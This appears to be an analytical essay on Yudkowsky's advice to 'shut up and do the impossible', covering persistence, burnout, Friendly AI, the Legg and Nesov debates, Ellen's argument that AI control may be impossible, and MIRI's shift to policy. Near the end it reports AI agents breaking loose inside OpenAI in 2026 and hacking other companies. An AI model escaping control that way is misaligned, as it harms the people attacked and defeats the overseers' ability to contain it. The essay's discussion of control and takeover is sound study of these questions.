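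Morton and Paul give a fuller answer. They observe that how much evidence people need to change their minds depends on the situation, and argue that it can be reasonable to require more after committing to a goal. A student who is still choosing a subject might drop English after one disastrous paper. But once she has committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't persuade her that she will never be good enough. Otherwise she would quit whenever another option looked more promising, and could finish a long project only if she was lucky enough to meet few setbacks.

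The student treats the exam as information about her present ability, changes how she studies and keeps track of further results. If the bad results mount up, she eventually has to lower her expectations sharply. Her commitment also doesn't cancel what she knew beforehand. Morton and Paul mention an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes, despite many attempts, and resolves to become a world-class runner. The resolution doesn't make it any more reasonable for that person to expect success.

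A reply, *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), objects that this account leaves it unclear how a person's reasoning before they commit fits with their reasoning afterwards. Two researchers could have the same evidence, yet one could be right to stay with a problem that the other would be right not to start. This is odd, but it may be worth accepting in order to be able to finish anything difficult.

How much bad news a person should tolerate also depends on how badly failure would hurt them. Morton and Paul point out that a student from a poor family who stays in a course and fails it may lose their funding and have to leave college. They suggest that people in this position may do better to watch for early signs of failure. Much the same seems true of a researcher with no savings and no other career to return to. Such a researcher should be especially careful with Yudkowsky's question about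 what needs to be done.

Yudkowsky's theory also suggests a test for when to quit, though he doesn't propose it. He expects study to make a confusing problem clearer, so if the problem is no clearer after several years, that is a reason to stop. In the invented example of 100 researchers, the 45 who never felt their problem getting easier also never solved it, so they could all have quit early without any solutions being lost. The test would be less reliable in real cases, because some people solve a problem suddenly after years of getting nowhere.

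### The personal cost

Yudkowsky gave up the AI-box game after his two losses. He had made a desperate effort, and he wrote that losing "wrecked me for that day and the day afterward". He also disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He had no rule for stopping, but he had a good reason to stop that was unrelated to his chances of winning the next game.

A lost game took up two days of Yudkowsky's time, whereas a failed research project can take up decades. He says there is nothing heroic about making more effort than a problem needs, and that people who can reduce the tension should do so, but he doesn't explain how. One commenter, who tended to freeze and panic under this kind of tension, asked for advice on calming down.

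Valentine (2022), in *Slack matters more than any outcome*, argues that forcing yourself towards a goal tends to backfire. Something that can adapt will resist being forced, Valentine says, and the struggle uses up your "slack", meaning your spare time, energy and freedom of action. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee every day grows less sensitive to caffeine and ends up needing coffee to feel normal. Valentine used to teach at the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and saw people there push themselves into new habits and later suffer injury or burnout.

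Valentine thinks Yudkowsky's actual point in "shut up and do the impossible" allows for all this, but thinks people usually hear "Push harder!" Valentine's remedy is to become willing to accept any outcome and to listen to whatever is resisting. This is hard to combine with intent to solve, where only one outcome counts as success.

A reader who reviewed the post found its case against force overstated. People often win by force against weaker opponents, the reader wrote, and jobs such as digging a ditch or paying the bills just need to be done. Working harder on an unsolved theorem doesn't make it harder to prove, either. But Valentine's warning does apply to the person working on it, who gets tired and starts to avoid the work. Valentine states the warning with far more certainty than a handful of personal examples can justify.

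Exhaustion may be especially harmful on confusing problems. *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things* points out that overworked people notice when they burn out, but not when they miss an idea they would have had if they were more rested. Missing ideas matters most when someone doesn't yet know how to solve the problem, which is also when Yudkowsky's advice is meant to help.

Some people accept the strain. The January 2024 essay *"What? Why would I choose cosmic energy over Katara?"* rejects spiritual detachment in favour of doing everything possible to improve loved ones' odds of survival. The essay compares this to dredging mud and says it improves one's thinking but is "not always fun".

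Nate Soares, who later led Yudkowsky's institute, has a gentler version of the advice. He suggests spending a few weeks without using the word "try" about yourself. Instead of "I'm trying to solve this math problem", you might say that you are following one promising approach, have two more in reserve and will ask for help if all three fail. When people can't foresee success, he wants them to describe smaller and smaller steps until they reach one they are definitely taking. A runner in tenth place, for example, shouldn't say "I'm winning a race."

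Soares finds that this often reveals something silly. He might say that he is trying to write the opening paragraph of a paper, then realise that he is sitting in front of a screen waiting for inspiration. He can then make an outline on a whiteboard instead. His method doesn't require desperation, and the plan for the maths problem includes when to get help. It works less well for someone who can't think of even one promising approach, though they will notice that they are only staring at the problem.

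## Friendly AI, the problem the advice was written for

Near the end of *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky tells readers that "building a Friendly AI is impossible" and that they shouldn't panic. He was working on the problem at the time, and meant only that it seemed impossible. He was sure it wasn't "truly impossible", but he didn't know whether it was beyond human ability, or beyond his own.

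### Distrusting easy answers

Yudkowsky used this claim to judge the proposals people kept bringing him, such as keeping an AI locked inside a computer, or building a community of AIs that would be Friendly as a whole even if no single member could be trusted. Explaining the flaws in each would have been "a whole long story", so his general rule was to be very suspicious of any solution that seems to need only an ordinary effort.

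A comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* shows the type of idea Yudkowsky had in mind. A reader suggested a roll-back system, so that if something went wrong with the AI, its makers could return it to an earlier state. This would restore the software, but it wouldn't undo anything the AI had already done in the world, and someone would still have to be alive and able to use it. Anyone following Yudkowsky's rule would have distrusted the idea at once, but they still wouldn't have known what was wrong with it, which is what the person proposing it most needs to hear.

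The rule also relies on an ambiguity in the word "impossible". Yudkowsky writes that shortcuts can't work "because Friendly AI is impossible". That would follow if Friendly AI were provably impossible, but then his own work would be hopeless too. If it only seems impossible, a newcomer with a simple idea could be the first to see a way to do it. Strassen's method for multiplying two-by-two matrices fits on a few lines, and anyone who knows school algebra can check it, yet nobody found it until 1969. Yudkowsky does say he supposes you could take a shortcut if one existed, though he had never found one.

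Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the September post, more usefully distinguished between a simple solution and one that is easy to find. He wrote that there might be a very simple solution, but people would have to understand the problem to find it. You can write down a winning lottery combination in five seconds, but you can't expect to guess it. So a short answer isn't suspect if the person offering it can explain why earlier ideas failed and how the new one avoids the same failure. Yudkowsky's rule is a sensible way to decide which proposals to read first, but it's a poor reason to reject a proposal without reading it.

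### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, doubted Yudkowsky's whole plan. As he understood it, Yudkowsky would work out an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI and only then build a powerful general AI. Legg thought anyone working on safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI. He thought Yudkowsky's small group was unlikely to finish first, because it had chosen a harder version of the problem than its many rivals and was using fewer of the available methods. If it didn't finish first, Legg wrote, its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future.

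One reader replied that if a rival was finishing a general AI just as Yudkowsky finished his theory, the two might be combined. Yudkowsky's answer makes this sound unlikely. He regarded Friendly AI as a particular kind of general AI, with large parts of the range of possible designs ruled out as unstable, so nobody could add good behaviour at the end as a separate module. He also told Legg that people can't see what the problem requires until they completely stop thinking about their rivals and how much time is left.

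Nesov argued that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome. He accepted thinking about how to build a general AI as a way to learn about Friendly AI, as long as people didn't really try to build one. Legg answered that most AI researchers he talked to thought AI safety was nuts. He would rather have a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered the danger. He aimed to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence), since that was probably the one that would matter.

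Nesov agreed that if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely, people should use a plan they knew had a 1% chance of working, since it would make survival ten times as likely. But he thought people would rarely be in that position. Someone who understood the problem well enough to find a real solution would usually be nearly certain that it worked, while someone who didn't understand the problem would have only a gut feeling about their chances.

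Legg was mostly predicting who would finish first, and Yudkowsky was describing what a safe AI would require, so both could be right. Legg's prediction about timing has held up well. Companies have built powerful AI systems without the kind of theory Yudkowsky wanted, and by the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded that its latest research push had largely failed. This doesn't show that Legg's alternative makes such systems safe enough.

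Another reason Yudkowsky didn't worry about rivals was his hope that anyone who learned enough to build a dangerous AI would also see the danger and stop, as he had in 2002. A later commenter objected that intelligent people may be more willing to risk other people's lives, or may work for institutions that push them to continue. Events have supported the commenter. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies went on building more powerful systems.

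### Self-doubt and arrogance

Some critics thought the trouble was Yudkowsky's character. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a LessWrong user called multifoliaterose argued that people naturally fit new evidence into whatever story makes them look good. Multifoliaterose suggested taking pride in self-doubt, so that bad news about your abilities also brings some satisfaction. The advice came from experience, since in high school multifoliaterose had believed they had a God-given mission to save the human race.

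Multifoliaterose suspected that Yudkowsky had a similar delusion of being the most important person in history, or nearly so. The evidence was thin. Another user had attributed this belief to Yudkowsky, and he hadn't denied it. Multifoliaterose later added that, reassuringly, Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about his abilities elsewhere.

One commenter answered by breaking the accusation into nine claims. Whether Yudkowsky's work matters more than most people's depends mainly on facts about the world, such as whether it is in danger and whether a Friendly AI is possible and would help. Only one premise is about Yudkowsky himself, that his work contributes to building a Friendly AI. If the other premises are true, even a small contribution would be very important, so believing that your work is unusually important isn't enough to show that you are deluded. The commenter still thought Yudkowsky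 was overconfident about his technical ability. The argument is good, but a person who wants to feel important may also be too ready to believe that the world is in the kind of danger they are equipped to deal with.

Multifoliaterose was also overconfident. In the comments, multifoliaterose gave Yudkowsky less than a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project. Another commenter roughly calculated the chance as at least one in 10,000, and pointed out that even someone who was 90% sure of the first figure and gave the second a 10% chance of being right should put the overall chance at about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than one in a billion. In 2014 multifoliaterose added a note saying that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI and that the post had carried "unnecessary negative connotations".

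Luke Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers about the same impression in 2012, in *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*. Many replied that the institute claimed too much and published too little. One reader recalled a claim that it had enough results in decision theory for 30 or 40 papers, but couldn't find anything it had published in any field of science. Another suggested that it do something amazing, such as ending poverty in Haiti or building an AI that could play Go. (Four years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players.)

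Another reader objected to the claim that the institute was the best place to donate money. To believe it, a donor had to accept that strong AI is possible, that Friendly AI is possible, that the institute could affect the outcome, and that more money would help it do so. If each of these claims independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. That could still justify a donation, but readers had to trust the institute on most of the claims.

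Muehlhauser defended Yudkowsky by citing *Creating Friendly AI*, which he considered far ahead of its time, and Yudkowsky's blog posts and very popular Harry Potter fan fiction. A critic replied that an outsider would see an 11-year-old text that its author now considered defunct, along with some esoteric blog posts, and would wonder what Harry Potter had to do with saving the world. Another reader had found the fan fiction "incredibly useful" for getting people their own age to take the risks seriously.

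None of this settles whether Friendly AI is possible. But the request for published results was fair, especially given Yudkowsky's rule about easy answers. Someone who dismisses other people's proposals without explaining each one's flaws is asking outsiders to trust their judgment, and published work lets outsiders check it.

### Is it provably impossible?

Remmelt Ellen (2023) argues in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* that Friendly AI may be provably impossible, in which case no amount of study will help. Ellen contrasts Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that an impossible problem may look easier after "a year or five" with his 2022 statement that people were not on course to solve alignment, as the Friendly AI problem is now called, in time. The problem had come to look harder to Yudkowsky, though he still didn't consider it impossible in principle. Ellen doesn't find this reassuring,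 because the mathematician David Hilbert was also confident that his programme to secure the foundations of mathematics would succeed, and Kurt Gödel proved that it couldn't.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Ellen quotes, wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a general AI. He added that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. But people spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply matrices before OpenAI's proof of November 2026 showed where the limit was, and engineers built flying machines without first proving that they could. Asking for a proof beforehand is more reasonable for superhuman AI, because a failure might kill everyone, whereas a failed aeroplane kills a few people.

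Yampolskiy has also collected impossibility results from other fields, which von Wendt and Ellen discuss in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, their summary of his paper. One well-known impossibility result is Rice's theorem, which came up when Ellen posted *The Control Problem* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It implies that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether its output will have some given property. But someone building an AI only needs to check one program, and can choose a design that makes checking easier. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but a program that prints one word and then ends clearly will. So although Rice's theorem rules out a universal safety test, it doesn't rule out a safe AI.

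Ellen's own argument is more specific. Ellen defines general AI as machinery that keeps learning and can maintain and replace all its own parts without human help. Controlling it requires repeatedly detecting what is happening, modeling it, simulating its effects, comparing them with a safety standard and correcting them. Every step misses something, because the AI is a small part of a much more complicated world, and the errors add up. Meanwhile, parts whose side effects happen to help produce more of the same parts will become more common, whatever anyone intended.

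Machines and people also need different conditions. Chip-making, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, which would burn us. Ellen concludes that the machinery would eventually change the planet until it suited machines, and everyone would die. Forrest Landry, the mentor who taught Ellen the argument, estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

The argument's weakest step is from incomplete control to insufficient control. A thermostat can't track every molecule of air, but it can keep a room warm. Ellen recognises that the real question is whether we can have enough control, and rightly warns that preventing every lethal side effect worldwide is much harder than controlling one product. But the post leaves out the formal reasoning needed to show that the task is impossible.

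One commenter found Ellen's scenario plausible but not inevitable, arguing that machines could expand into the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life, and that nobody had shown a superintelligence couldn't keep human-friendly values. Ellen answered that the danger comes from side effects that nobody plans or notices, not from what the machines decide to do. This only partly answers the objection, because a superintelligence that cared about people would have a reason to look for such side effects and would be better at finding them than we are.

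The argument also depends on how much safety is enough. Ellen wants a guarantee that the chance of extinction will stay below some limit over the long term, which in theory means forever. No civilisation with a constant yearly risk of dying out could meet that standard, with or without AI. At a risk of 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000. A reader of *Designing for Perpetual Control*, which makes a related argument, noted that humanity also seems to be a "perpetual learning machine", so the same logic would apply to our control of ourselves. In practice Ellen is concerned with decades to centuries, which is a fairer standard. But the argument would then need an estimate of how quickly the danger grows, and Landry's figure is the only one Ellen gives.

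Ellen also suggests spending a few million dollars to investigate whether alignment is possible. The funder Open Philanthropy had already spent tens of millions on technical research that assumes it is. The suggestion doesn't depend on the argument being right, since even people who expect alignment to be possible could learn from a precise account of why it might not be.

### Yudkowsky's later position

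In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity almost certainly wouldn't solve alignment and should try to die "with dignity". He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so improving the odds from 1:99 to 2:99 counts for as much as improving them from 1:9 to 2:9. As *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* puts it, he changed the goal from surviving to making survival more likely. This does depart from *Trying to Try*, which warns against that change of goal. Yudkowsky could reply that humanity's odds are a fact about the world, whatever people feel about their efforts. But nobody can measure those odds, so people again have to judge for themselves whether they have done enough. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the aim of raising the log odds but found Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing". (A card player's "outs"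 are the cards that could still save a losing hand.)

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a strategy update the following January, it said it thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states MIRI's view that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Seeking a halt only postpones the original problem, because MIRI wants the halt to last only until people understand AI much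 better. In the meantime, MIRI is trying to get the world's major governments to agree to stop, which also looks impossible.

Companies are still struggling to control the AI systems they have. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is. When Yudkowsky gave his view in the August debate, his opponent Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.
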